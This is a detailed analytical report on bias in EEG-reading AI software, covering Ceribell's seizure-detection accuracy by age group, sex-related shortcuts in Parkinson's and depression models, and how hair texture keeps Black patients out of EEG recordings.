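These are the results at the Frequent level, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Infants' ages are postmenstrual, counted from the first day of the mother's last period before pregnancy, so 37 to 44 weeks covers babies around full term.

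| File | Age group | Episodes | Sensitivity | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K191301 | Adults | Not listed | 94.7% (90.0–97.3) | 0.215 (0.119–0.351) |
| K241589 | 1–11 years | 129 | 96.1% (88.4–99.3) | 0.270 (0.245–0.299) |
| K241589 | 12–17 years | 77 | 87.0% (73.2–93.6) | 0.214 (0.192–0.239) |
| K241589 | 18 and over | 140 | 95.7% (91.3–98.4) | 0.134 (0.125–0.145) |
| K252070 | 25–36 weeks | 76 | 88.2% (74.2–98.4) | 0.357 (0.281–0.458) |
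| K252070 | 37–44 weeks | 171 | 90.6% (83.9–94.8) | 0.153 (0.127–0.183) |
| K252070 | Over 44 weeks, under 1 year | 54 | 98.1% (91.2–100) | 0.219 (0.181–0.264) |
| K260998 (epileptiform abnormalities) | 1–11 years | 54 | 98.1% (90.2–100) | 0.350 (0.315–0.386) |
| K260998 (epileptiform abnormalities) | 12–17 years | 27 | 96.3% (81.5–100) | 0.265 (0.234–0.297) |
| K260998 (epileptiform abnormalities) | 18 and over | 94 | 98.9% (94.4–100) | 0.268 (0.248–0.289) |

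In the 2025 test, teenagers had 77 of the 346 seizure episodes but 10 of the 21 that the software missed. Its sensitivity was 8.7 percentage points lower for teenagers than for adults, and the published intervals suggest a true gap of about 1 to 23 points. Chance could explain the difference, since there were several groups to compare, but a hospital that treats teenagers should take it seriously. The gap seems to come mostly from briefer seizures, because at the Abundant level the software found 21 of the teenagers' 22 episodes.

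Young children had about twice as many false alarms as adults. The rates work out at 6.5 per patient per day for young children and 3.2 for adults. A ward monitoring ten young children around the clock could therefore expect about 65 a day. Staff who get that many may start to ignore them, and a real seizure that the software detected could then go untreated.

Ceribell also compared results by hospital, by length of recording and, for infants, by sex. It reports "acceptable variation" in each case but does not publish the figures. The seizure files contain no results by race, ethnicity or hair type, although hair can affect the contact between electrode and scalp. The 2026 file does include figures by hospital. Ceribell's artefact reduction improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 2.01 decibels more than a rival program did on recordings from Temple University Hospital, but by only 0.05 decibels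 more on those from Massachusetts General Hospital.

### Who had to reach 70%?

Before the 2019 test, Ceribell set a minimum standard that it still uses. At each alert level, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 70%, and the upper limit for false alarms must be no more than 0.446 per hour. Using the lower limit for sensitivity is sensible because it makes a small test less likely to pass by luck. In 2019 the software also had to match Persyst 13 to within a margin of 10%.

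In April 2025, Ceribell applied the rule to each age group as well as to everyone together, and reported that every group passed. In the infant test it reported a pass only "in the overall dataset", and it did the same in 2026. Neither file explains the change. The table gives sensitivity at the two higher alert levels, with the published lower limit in brackets:

| Age group | Abundant | Continuous |
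|---|---|---|
| 1–11 years | 96.7% (87.5) | 92.6% (76.0) |
| 12–17 years | 95.5% (73.3) | 100% (100) |
| 18 and over | 96.7% (88.4) | 93.5% (78.3) |
| 25–36 weeks | 92.0% (69.2) | 75.0% (60.0) |
| 37–44 weeks | 90.9% (78.2) | 100% (75.3) |
| Over 44 weeks, under 1 year | 91.3% (68.4) | 92.3% (62.5) |

The infant software would not have passed if Ceribell had applied the rule to each group, as it did in April. Four of the infant results fall below 70%. For the most premature babies, the software would also have failed on false alarms at the Frequent level, where the upper limit was 0.458.

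The test was too small to establish adequate sensitivity in premature babies at the Continuous level, so the result doesn't show that the software works badly in them. The premature group had only eight episodes at that level, of which the software found six. Even if it had found all eight, the exact lower limit would have been 63%, below the 70% needed to pass. Clearing 70% by that method requires at least 11 episodes, all detected.

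The teenagers' pass in April is also less secure than it looks. Their result at the Continuous level was ten out of ten, for which Ceribell published a bootstrap interval of 100% to 100%. Seven months later, in the infant file, it switched to the exact method for any result of 100%. That method gives a lower limit of 69% for ten out of ten, so the teenagers would have narrowly failed. In 2026 Ceribell went back to publishing intervals of 100% to 100%, including for groups with eight and nine episodes. Even the exact limits are somewhat generous, because they treat episodes as independent when several can come from one patient.

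A minimum threshold also cannot show that accuracy is equal between groups, because software with a lower limit of 71% in one group and 95% in another would pass in both.

### Updates after clearance

Ceribell can change its model, whereas Holberg has locked autoSCORE's. When the FDA cleared the April and November 2025 products, it also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker intends to make and how it will test them. Ceribell may release updates within the plan without a new 510(k) application. In December 2025, the FDA also authorised a plan for the company's delirium monitor (FDA, 2025).

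The plans for the seizure software cover retraining on more data and optimising the algorithm. Before releasing each update, Ceribell must test it on independent recordings against the same acceptance criteria as before. The company must then update the manual and notify customers.

If Ceribell collects more recordings from teenagers, it can retrain the software and release the improvement without waiting for another review, which could help close gaps between groups. But an update could also improve average performance while making it worse for one group. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the updated software must pass testing again for each age group, or whether customers will receive new results by age.

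Suppose an update to the infant software missed half of the premature babies' 76 episodes at the Frequent level, and the missed episodes were all too brief to reach the higher levels. If nothing else changed, overall sensitivity at the Frequent level would fall from 91% to 82%. Its lower limit would be roughly 74%, and the update would probably still pass. The full plan may contain a rule against such an update, but a hospital cannot tell from the public summary.

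Hospitals could check each update on their own patients, but their contract with Ceribell may prevent this. Ceribell's *Purchase Terms and Conditions* (2025) forbid customers to use the technology for "any benchmarking activity". The clause doesn't define benchmarking. It is probably aimed at competitors and may not cover a hospital's safety audit, but Ceribell can end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken a restriction. A hospital should get written permission for subgroup testing before it signs.

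Adding electrodes is another possible improvement. In February, the FDA (2026) cleared a Ceribell headset with up to 20 electrodes, which could cover the top of the head. Ceribell submitted tests of the headset's electrical performance and safety on skin but not of seizure detection, so the existing accuracy figures do not show how much the software would gain from the extra channels.

### From the recorder to the company

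Recordings go from the headband to the recorder and then to Ceribell's cloud portal, so the company holds a copy from the start. By the end of 2024, hospitals had used the system on more than 200,000 patients. Ceribell writes in its annual report that it used portions of its database of recordings to build its seizure algorithm and intends to use the database for other conditions. It names delirium and stroke among its targets.

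Under the purchase terms, the hospital keeps ownership of the data and grants Ceribell a worldwide, irrevocable licence to use and disclose it, but not to sell it. Ceribell may use the data to develop and improve its products "in a form that does not identify Customer as the source thereof". The licence continues after the contract ends, and Ceribell owns any resulting improvements.

"Customer" in these terms means the hospital. Read literally, the clause requires Ceribell to hide which hospital a recording came from, but not the patient's identity. US health privacy law and any business associate agreement still protect patients. A business associate agreement is a contract that governs how a vendor handles patient records, and it becomes part of the terms if the parties sign one. A hospital can check that agreement for the de-identification method and any limit on training.

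A licence from the hospital is also different from a patient's consent. The clause does not mention consent, state a basis in privacy law for training on recordings, or require anyone to tell patients. Many patients would have been too ill to consent when staff put the headband on, but someone could tell them or their families later.

According to the Defense Health Agency's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2026), recordings from US military hospitals are stored in a government section of Amazon's cloud, and the stated purpose is to support health care. Ceribell's system receives personal details from another system rather than from the patient, so patients can object only at that other system. To object, a patient would first have to know that the hospital sends data to Ceribell.

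Reuse on this scale does benefit accuracy across groups. Ceribell could test its software on 450 children under 12 and 392 teenagers because it took recordings from routine care without selecting patients. As in the Montreal study, asking for consent might have made the set less representative. Hospitals could ask for something in return, such as a notice explaining the reuse to patients, and a table of results by age with every update.

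## Sex differences in models for Parkinson's disease and depression

Holberg and Ceribell published the accuracy of their software by age but not by sex. The main comparisons of men and women come from research models, many of them for Parkinson's disease or depression, and most of the tests are small. The concern is that a network trained to find a disease may be partly detecting the patient's sex, because networks can often tell a man's EEG from a woman's.

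### Telling sex from a normal EEG

Human readers cannot reliably tell a patient's sex from an EEG. Van Putten and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, trained a deep network that identified sex correctly about 80% of the time. Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, examined what such a network uses to do this.

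They took one recording per adult from a public archive of patients at Temple University Hospital, using only recordings that neurologists had labelled normal. They trained on 1,140 patients and tested on 142 others, 81 women and 61 men. Their network was deliberately small, with 6,400 adjustable weights compared with 9 million in van Putten's. It slid 16 short learned patterns along each four-second stretch of EEG and measured how closely each one matched. Half of the patterns counted towards "male" and half towards "female", and a vote across 50 stretches decided each patient's predicted sex.

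The network was simple enough for the researchers to trace each answer back to the moments and channels that produced it. In the raw recordings, it told men from women mostly by an artefact, the QRS complex, which is the sharp electrical spike of each heartbeat. It could not identify sex from the heart channel alone, so the useful difference probably arises as the signal travels through the body to the scalp.

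Jochmann and colleagues then removed heart and eye artefacts with independent component analysis, which splits a recording into separate sources so that researchers can delete the unwanted ones. When they retrained the network on the cleaned data, accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. This drop amounts to about six of the 142 patients, so its true size is uncertain, but the network could still distinguish men from women without the heartbeat signal.

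Two more experiments narrowed down what the network was using to tell the sexes apart. Shuffling the time points within each stretch destroys every waveform but keeps the pattern of voltages across the scalp at each instant, and the network still reached 68% accuracy. Shifting the channels in time relative to each other keeps the waveforms but disrupts that pattern, and accuracy fell to 61%, not significantly better than calling everyone female. The researchers suspect that the network relied more on anatomy than on brain activity. Skull thickness may be one reason, since *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* notes that females tend to have thinner skulls, which could make their EEG signals larger.

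Jochmann and colleagues advise researchers to remove artefacts even from very large datasets and to check what their networks rely on. They also recommend testing disease classifiers for sex bias, for example by training one model only on men and another only on women and comparing how well each does on the same sex.

They conclude that practically any EEG network could detect sex, which is probably too strong. In *Dance of the Neurons*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Ghaemi and colleagues detected sex with 60% to 80% accuracy across three archives. Their best result, 79%, came from training on the whole Temple archive and testing on a subset of it, and they do not mention removing the test patients from the training data. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), eight EEG foundation models scored only 0.53 to 0.64 at telling men from women in one research dataset, where guessing would score about 0.5.

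### How sex becomes a diagnostic shortcut

A network that can detect a patient's sex can learn to use it to diagnose disease only if the disease is more common in one sex in the training data.

If most of the ill patients in the training data are men, a network can quickly reduce its error early in training by raising the score of every recording that looks male. Traces of sex are present throughout a recording, whereas signs of the disease may be faint or occasional, so the network may well learn the traces of sex first. It can later learn real signs of disease, but it still adds to the scores of recordings that look male. Since the same threshold applies to everyone, an ill woman then needs stronger signs of disease than an ill man to be flagged. Testing on patients from the same source won't expose the problem, because illness is more common in men there too, so the shortcut raises the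 test accuracy.

In an extreme hypothetical case, a training set has 500 men and 500 women, and 70% of the men and 30% of the women are ill. A model that labels every man ill and every woman healthy, based on sex alone, would be right about 350 ill men and 350 healthy women. Its accuracy would be 70%, but it would miss all 150 ill women. In a clinic where half of each sex is ill, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

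A real network would sometimes misidentify sex. If it identified sex correctly 78% of the time for both men and women, as in the raw Temple recordings, and based its diagnoses on sex alone, it would detect 78% of the ill men and 22% of the ill women. Its overall accuracy would be 61%, which might be mistaken for a weak ability to detect disease.

A model trained on driving data came close to the extreme case. *Human-Centered Multi-Sensor Framework for Identifying Driving Patterns Associated with Cognitive Decline* describes the model, which was trained on 51 people. Ten of them had mild cognitive impairment, and nine of those ten were women. The model flagged eight of the nine women with impairment, but also 12 of the 14 healthy women. It gave the only man with impairment a lower score than it gave any healthy man.

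Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues found the reverse in the NMT archive, where their network detected abnormal recordings about equally well in men and women, even though sex was detectable in the same data. The archive has twice as many men as women, but about the same share of each sex has an abnormal EEG. Having fewer women is therefore a different problem from having a different illness rate in women, and only a difference in illness rate makes sex a useful shortcut for a network.

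### Parkinson's disease: 11 women

Kurbatskaya, Jaramillo-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing gender fairness in EEG-based machine learning detection of Parkinson's disease*, evaluated an existing model using recordings from 169 people, 84 of them with Parkinson's disease. The recordings came from Medellín in Colombia, Turku in Finland, and Iowa City and San Diego in the United States. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. It uses features selected from a set of 203, which measure the strength of different brain rhythms at 29 electrodes. The researchers trained it on 118 people and tested it on the other 51.

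| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 32 | 19 |
| With Parkinson's disease (implied by the published rates) | 14 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 63.7% |
| Sensitivity | 88.4% | 46.1% |
| Specificity | 74.3% | 88.0% |

The difference in accuracy has become a standard example of bias in EEG models, and Hanley and colleagues cite it as evidence that performance gaps already exist. But it comes from only 25 patients with Parkinson's disease. The model detected the disease in about 12 of the 14 men and about 5 of the 11 women. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.08, so chance could plausibly explain the gap in sensitivity.

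Kurbatskaya and colleagues call the difference significant. Their 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in women runs from 32% to 60%, which is too narrow for 11 patients. The exact intervals, 17% to 77% for 5 out of 11 women and 57% to 98% for 12 out of 14 men, overlap considerably.

There are still reasons to take the gap seriously. Sensitivity was lower in women at all four centres, although two of the centres had only one or two ill women in the test set. The mix of centres doesn't explain the gap, because most of the men came from Medellín, where the model did relatively badly, and the largest group of women came from Turku, where it did best.

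Using sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis is also an unlikely explanation. Across the whole dataset, 45 of the 89 men and 39 of the 80 women had Parkinson's disease, so sex was almost no help in predicting who was ill. The random split left the disease slightly more common among the men in the training set, but guessing by sex in that set would have been right only about 54% of the time.

A lower threshold for women might not solve the problem, because the model seems to separate ill from healthy people less well in women, although the counts are too small to be sure. Its sensitivity was lower and its specificity higher for women than for men, the same pattern as for children in autoSCORE's tests. But the diagnostic odds ratio here is about 6 for women and 22 for men, whereas autoSCORE's was no lower for children than for adults. The published areas under the curve don't help settle this,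 because they equal the average of sensitivity and specificity, which happens when researchers calculate them from the yes-or-no outputs instead of the scores.

The paper's explanation is that men had more activity than women at certain frontal and parietal electrodes, which made the disease easier to detect in men. It supports this by comparing features between the sexes, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Separate models trained for men and women selected 188 and 181 of the 203 features, with 169 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 168, so the overlap doesn't show whether the same features matter in both sexes.

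Disease severity could also explain the difference in accuracy between men and women. The model detected the disease in every man with a severe case, and the women it missed had low or moderate scores for movement symptoms. If the women in the test set were less severely ill, their disease would have been harder to detect. Medication could also matter, because patients at three centres had taken levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, before the recording, while most in Turku had not.

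Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) reports that sex differences in performance persisted even in datasets balanced by sex and illness. *Causal Forest Machine Learning Analysis of Parkinson's Disease* found better detection in women using brain scans. This is some evidence against the idea that Parkinson's disease is generally harder to detect in women, but scans and EEGs measure different things.

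### Depression: four measures of fairness

Illness rates do differ by sex in the depression data that Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data*, examined:

| Dataset | Men | Men with depression | Women | Women with depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz | 37 | 17 (46%) | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| MODMA | 33 | 13 (39%) | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Rest | 47 | 12 (26%) | 74 | 34 (46%) |

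Kwok and colleagues trained three networks. Deep-Asymmetry detects patterns in how the strength of brain rhythms differs between pairs of electrodes. GTSAN and 1DCNN-LSTM also track how the signal changes over time. The paper gives no results for GTSAN on Rest, which leaves eight combinations of network and dataset.

The researchers measured fairness with four ratios. Each divides the result for the sex with fewer people in the dataset by the result for the other sex. A ratio of 1 means the two results are equal, and the researchers accept anything from 0.80 to 1.20.

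- Statistical parity compares the share of people the model flags, whether or not they are ill.
- Equal opportunity compares sensitivity.
- Equalised odds requires both sensitivity and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people flagged) to be equal. The published values appear to be the ratio of false positive rates.
- Equal accuracy compares the share of correct answers.

The measures can give opposite results for the same model. In the earlier example, the model that flagged every man correctly classified 70% of the men and 70% of the women. It therefore gets a perfect score for equal accuracy, even though it missed every ill woman. It scores zero on the other three measures when the women's rate is divided by the men's.

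Kwok and colleagues then tried five ways of correcting bias, two of which change the training data. Data augmentation creates extra examples of the less common sex by blending pairs of recordings, and massaging changes some of the labels until the same share of each sex is labeled depressed.

Reweighing doesn't change the labels but makes some examples count for more during training. Each person gets a weight equal to the overall share of people with their label, divided by the share of their own sex with that label. In the earlier example, an ill woman would get a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and an ill man 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The 150 ill women would then count as 250 people, as would the 350 ill men, and guessing by sex would no longer help.

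Regularisation adds a penalty during training when sensitivity or false positive rates differ between the sexes. After training, reject option classification changes borderline results for the less common sex.

This table counts how many of the eight combinations fell within the accepted range:

| Correction | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Equal accuracy | Average accuracy |
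|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| Data augmentation | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| Massaging | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 87% |
| Reweighing | 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 90% |
| Regularisation | 3 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 89% |
| Reject option | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 93% |

By Kwok and colleagues' standard, sensitivity and accuracy were already similar in men and women before any correction. Massaging improved statistical parity the most and regularisation improved equalised odds the most, but both made the models less accurate. The researchers conclude that existing methods cannot deal with the bias.

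Statistical parity is a poor measure of bias here, though. If 62% of the women and 46% of the men in Mumtaz are depressed, a model that made no mistakes would score 1.35 and fail. Deep-Asymmetry was 98.5% accurate on that dataset and scored 1.32. On Rest, where a larger share of the men are depressed, a perfect model would score 0.56, and Deep-Asymmetry scored 0.54. These failures mostly reflect the different rates of depression among the women and men in the datasets.

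Forcing statistical parity can also make a diagnostic tool worse. With 1DCNN-LSTM on MODMA, massaging improved statistical parity from 1.60 to an almost perfect 1.00, but accuracy fell from 96% to 83%. The ratio of sensitivities also fell from 1.16 to 0.73, so the network went from detecting a larger share of depressed women than of depressed men to detecting a much smaller share.

Equalised odds is more relevant to patients, but these datasets are too small to measure it. Mumtaz has eight healthy women and MODMA has nine. One or two false positives can move the ratio from zero to well above the accepted range. If the model wrongly flags some women but no men, the ratio becomes infinite, as it does for several published values.

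Accuracies as high as 99.5% in a dataset of 58 people also need explaining. The networks work on short stretches of EEG, and the authors used the data splits that came with each dataset without stating whether these kept each person's stretches out of both the training and test data at once. If the same people were in both, a network could do well partly by recognising them, and the fairness results would be weak evidence about new patients.

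Fairness measures can also conflict in larger fields than EEG. The trade publication AuntMinnieEurope reports that a pneumonia model for chest X-rays was more accurate in men. Correcting the model reduced the overall performance gap but widened the gap in sensitivity, which improved more in men than in women.

### Separating sex from everything else

A gap in accuracy between men and women may come from a factor other than sex that differs between the two groups. *Opportunities and Challenges for Clinical Practice in Detecting Depression Using EEG* lists medication, anxiety disorders and hormonal status among the factors that can confound depression models. If more of the depressed women than men in a dataset take antidepressants, a model could partly detect the drugs' effects on the EEG and appear to work better in women.

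Zorzet, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring sex-related Biases in Deep Learning Models for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, show how easily a simple comparison between the sexes can mislead. They used neural networks to classify from the EEG whether a volunteer was imagining moving the left or the right hand, and accuracy was higher for women. The researchers then measured how distinct the two kinds of signal were in each person's raw recording. Differences in distinctness explained most of the gap, and the networks helped most in people whose signals were hard to tell apart.

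Large clinical datasets have the same problem. *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) examines software that identifies sleep stages, using 6,633 clinical recordings. The women were on average 4.1 years younger than the men and had 8.6 fewer breathing interruptions an hour, so a simple comparison by sex would also reflect differences in age and severity of illness. The analysis puts age, sex and severity into one statistical model to separate their effects.

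Matching patients is another solution. In the Temple archive, patients with abnormal EEGs are older than those with normal ones, so a model could use age as a shortcut. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) matched 921 pairs of patients, one normal and one abnormal, of the same sex and within five years of age. It found that age alone did not explain how well models performed on the archive, although the feature it studied, the overall slope of the EEG's frequency spectrum, is related to both age and abnormality.

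A smaller study can at least train a model on age and sex alone and see how well it performs. *Explainable machine learning for Alzheimer's disease characterization using small-sample EEG data* reports an area under the curve of 0.58 for such a model and 0.912 for one using EEG. This check takes very little work and would detect the crudest shortcuts. It would not reveal a model that works on both sexes but works better on one.

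### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More researchers now report results by sex, and some models do better in females while others do better in males. *Deep Learning Approaches for Sleep Apnea Classification from Polysomnographic EEG Signals* (2026) covers 575 children, and all the successful models did better in girls. Performance peaked at ages 8 and 10 and was worse in the youngest children and in teenagers. In *An explainable machine learning model based on multidimensional task-state electroencephalography*, a model for identifying attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with dyslexia did almost equally well in both sexes, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each diagnostic group) of 0.826 in females and 0.822 in males.

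EEG may even reduce a gap between the sexes that comes from other tests. *EEG recordings during visuo‐attentive task reduce sex bias in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Amato, Lassi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who felt that their memory or thinking was getting worse. Models using only clinical data had an area under the curve of 0.75 in men and 0.63 in women. Adding EEG features raised these to 0.77 and 0.75. The result is encouraging, but the study had only 19 healthy controls. The paper also reports 119 patients, while its table lists 85 women and 44 men, a total of 129.

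There is even less evidence on ethnicity. Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, pretrained one model mainly on American and European recordings and another on the same data plus recordings from 9,663 people in South Asia. They then tested how well each model distinguished Indian patients with epilepsy from those with conditions that resemble it. The extra recordings raised balanced accuracy from 48.4% to 60.7%. The test set had only 20 patients, so the difference amounts to two or three people. The South Asian recordings also came from different machines, so the gain may be unrelated to ethnicity.

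Large studies comparing the accuracy of clinical EEG models by sex or ethnicity are still hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection and Monitoring* cites an analysis of 62 studies of AI for EEG. Fewer than 5% of them (at most three) tested accuracy by age, sex or education, and fewer than 12% reported ethnicity. *Beyond the label "major depressive disorder"* reports that half of the depression studies it reviews had 80 participants or fewer, far too few to reliably detect a ten-point gap in sensitivity between groups.

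Health authorities have started to ask for such evidence. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, assessed AI software for reading EEGs in suspected epilepsy and, in draft guidance from June 2026, recommended it only for research. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* (2026) notes that the key studies gave no separate results for people whose EEGs are hard to interpret, such as those with learning disabilities or dementia. NICE chose newborns, children and adults as subgroups, but not men and women or ethnic groups.

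### Should the model know the patient's sex?

autoSCORE already takes the patient's age and gender as inputs, and some research models do much the same. The depression detector in *A Novel Demographic Indicator Fusion Network (DIFNet) for Dynamic Fusion of EEG* uses age, sex and years of education. The argument for this is that the same EEG can mean different things in different people. Bayes' rule separates the two ways in which sex could matter:

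odds of illness given the EEG and sex = strength of the EEG evidence for that sex × odds of illness for that sex

An EEG pattern is stronger evidence of illness the more likely it is in an ill person than in a healthy person of the same sex. If a rhythm is normal in women but a warning sign in men, a model must account for the patient's sex to classify it correctly. *Demographic-Aware Transfer Learning for Sleep Stage Classification in Clinical Polysomnography* (2026) offers some support. A general sleep model's agreement with the reference labels in women rose by 4.0% after further training on women only. All of the specialised versions improved, though, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training itself.

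Using the odds of illness for each sex is more contentious. In the example where 70% of the men and 30% of the women are ill, the correct probability of illness after an uninformative EEG is 70% for a man and 30% for a woman. Suppose the EEG evidence is equally good in both sexes, with an area under the curve of 0.86, the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the model flags anyone above 50%. If the model ignores the difference in illness rates, it finds 77% of ill people of either sex. Including the difference raises overall accuracy from 77% to 81%, but sensitivity rises to 91% in men and falls to 57% in women, so the model misses 64 of 150 ill women instead of 34.

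Including patients' sex in a model can make it more accurate overall but less accurate for ill women. The overall gain also depends on correct illness rates, and the rates in a training set partly reflect which patients doctors referred and diagnosed. If doctors have overlooked a disease in women, the model will learn to miss it in women too. A neurologist who already takes the patient's sex into account may count it twice when using the model's result.

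These are good reasons to hide sex from a model, but deleting it from the inputs is not enough, because the network may still detect it in the signal. It would then treat some women as men and some men as women, which is not much fairer. Researchers can instead train a network so that a second network cannot recover sex from its internal representation. *NeuroPriv* (2026) does this for sex, age group and identity in recordings from wearable devices. This approach may also remove signs of disease that differ between men and women.

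For a diagnostic aid, it is probably better to include the patient's sex as an input but train the model on data reweighted so that the illness rate is the same in both sexes. The model can then learn that a rhythm means different things in men and women, but training does not reward it for scoring men higher simply because more of them are ill. The neurologist can account for local illness rates afterwards. Including sex as an input also makes the model easier to check, since a hospital can enter the other sex for the same recording and see how much the score changes. A large change would show that the stated sex affects the score, but the network could still be using signs of sex in the EEG itself if the change is small.

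## Hair and electrodes: who is missing from the recordings

Standard electrodes often fail to reach the scalp through thick, coiled or braided hair, which is most common among people of African descent. Developers may therefore have few recordings from people with such hair to train or test on, and the ones they have may be noisier. This may make it hard to measure a model's accuracy for this group, whereas researchers can compare accuracy between men and women, or children and adults, because their test sets contain recordings from both groups.

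### How hair affects the signal

Technologists put gel, paste or salt water between the electrode and the skin to carry the current. Hair in the gap reduces the area of contact and raises the impedance. The voltage then divides between the electrode and the amplifier:

measured voltage = scalp voltage × amplifier impedance / (amplifier impedance + electrode impedance)

Etienne, Laroia and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Electrodes for Reliable EEG Recordings on Coarse and Curly Hair*, measured an impedance of about 4.5 megaohms at 30 Hz with standard electrodes on unbraided, tightly coiled hair. They give the input impedance of a modern amplifier as about 500 megaohms, so less than 1% of the voltage would be lost. With an input impedance of 10 megaohms, the loss would be 31%.

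With modern equipment, the main problem is noise. Mains wiring induces a similar hum at every electrode, and the amplifier removes most of it by subtracting one electrode's signal from another's. The subtraction works less well when one electrode has a much higher impedance than the other. A loose electrode also shifts when the patient moves, which can produce swings larger than any brain signal.

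Adding more gel can make the recording worse. Louis, Webster and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hair me out* that the extra gel may spread across the scalp and connect neighbouring electrodes. The two electrodes then pick up nearly the same voltage, so a bipolar channel between them goes almost flat, and a small discharge in that area could disappear from the recording.

Coiled hair also pushes back against caps and lifts the electrodes. Straightening the hair first may not help for long, since humidity, sweat or the gel itself can make it coil again. There is only weak evidence for another common explanation, that African hair absorbs less liquid. Cruse, Razaie and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation*, point out that the absorption data come from one person.

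Hairstyle matters as well as texture. Cornrows block an electrode if a braid covers its position, but they help if the parting between braids falls there. A rule against all braids can therefore turn away patients whose scalp is easy to reach. *How One Patient's Textured Hair Nearly Kept Her From a Needed EEG* (KFF Health News) describes a New York clinic that told Sadé Lewis to come with her hair loose, then cancelled her EEG when she wanted to keep her hair in small twists. She thought loose hair would make her scalp harder to reach. The clinic later recorded her EEG with the twists in and had no difficulty.

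### Where the recordings are lost

Recruitment is the first stage at which some groups go missing from EEG data. *Generalizability of developmental EEG* (Morales, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 700 articles on EEG research in children. Across the 182 studies that gave usable numbers, the median share of White participants was 78%, a figure that other papers often cite. When the participants in those studies were pooled, 55% were White and 9% were Black. One large study with only Asian participants accounts for much of the difference between the two White percentages. Morales and colleagues suspect that samples were less diverse than these figures suggest, because studies with few minority participants may be less likely to report race. They left out clinical journals such as *Epilepsia*, so their figures describe research volunteers, not the hospital patients whose recordings train most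 epilepsy software.

Some researchers exclude people by hair type before meeting them. Cruse and colleagues found that 42 of 76 EEG studies (55%) advertised to students at the University of Birmingham listed hair texture as a reason for exclusion. In their survey, 48% of White respondents had taken part in an EEG study, compared with 21% of Black respondents. The survey is weak evidence because only 24 Black students answered and the reported count for White students works out to 52%, not 48%.

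Others stay away because of what taking part involves. A child's braids can cost $50 to $200 and are meant to last for weeks, so parents may refuse an EEG that would ruin them (Adams, Scott and colleagues, 2024, *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity*). Women who wear a hijab may not know whether a man will be in the room. Cruse and colleagues recommend offering a female operator to fit the cap, which the participant can then cover with a light hijab.

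Patients who do attend may be difficult to record. Louis and colleagues read the manuals for three popular research systems and found that they gave no instructions for thick, curly hair and pictured only people with straight hair. Brain Products, one of the three manufacturers, has published *Inclusivity in EEG Research*, a set of tips for thick natural hair.

Hospital figures suggest that serious difficulties are uncommon, or at least that staff seldom write them down. Jean Baptiste, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A wireless EEG system may mitigate hair texture biases*, recorded 400 children with wired and wireless systems at the same time. Staff noted hair-related complications in the medical records of three children, all with the wired system. The researchers conclude that wireless systems may be more accessible, but a difference of three to none could easily be due to chance (p =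 0.25 on an exact paired test). The wireless system's manufacturer helped fund the study. The abstract doesn't give the number of children with coiled hair, so the complication rate among them could be far higher than three in 400.

The last exclusions happen after the recording, when software or a researcher rejects noisy data. Psychologist Sarah Haigh's team unintentionally biased its own study this way. Haigh, whom Etienne and colleagues quote, describes occasionally discarding a dataset because it had too many noisy signals and finding that it often came from someone with coarse, curly hair.

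Automatic rules can magnify a small difference in contact. A typical rule discards a stretch of EEG if the voltage in any channel goes beyond 100 microvolts in either direction. If each channel breaks the limit in a proportion p of stretches, independently of the others, a recording with n channels loses:

share rejected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a rule discards all 19 channels whenever any one of them is bad, and channels fail independently. If each channel is bad 2% of the time, the rule removes 32% of the recording, and at 5% it removes 62%. Real channels often fail together, which makes the loss smaller, but dropping only the bad channel would still save a lot of data.

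Even the recordings that are kept may differ slightly. *The effect of hair type and texture on electroencephalography* (Lees, Ram and colleagues, 2024) studied 213 people aged 17 to 19, using the amount of gel needed as a measure of hair volume. Greater hair volume was associated with small but systematic differences in signal quality and amplitude. Adjusting for gel volume removed most of the differences between groups. This adjustment helps researchers compare averages, but it helps a diagnostic model reading one patient's EEG only if the model also takes gel volume into account.

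Few studies report rejection rates by race, and the best recent figures come from laboratories that had adapted their methods. In *Open Communication Can Lead to Equivalent EEG Data Quality for Black Women* (2026), researchers made minor changes to recruitment and cap fitting and did not have to exclude any Black participant's data. The signal quality of these participants' recordings was at least as good as that of the other groups.

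### The 2026 equivalence study

*Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups* (Fakorede, Liao and colleagues, 2026) formally tested for equivalence between 17 White adults and 17 adults from underrepresented groups, matched for age and sex. In the second group, nine people were Black, six Asian, one Hispanic and one of mixed race, and nine of the 17 had textured hair.

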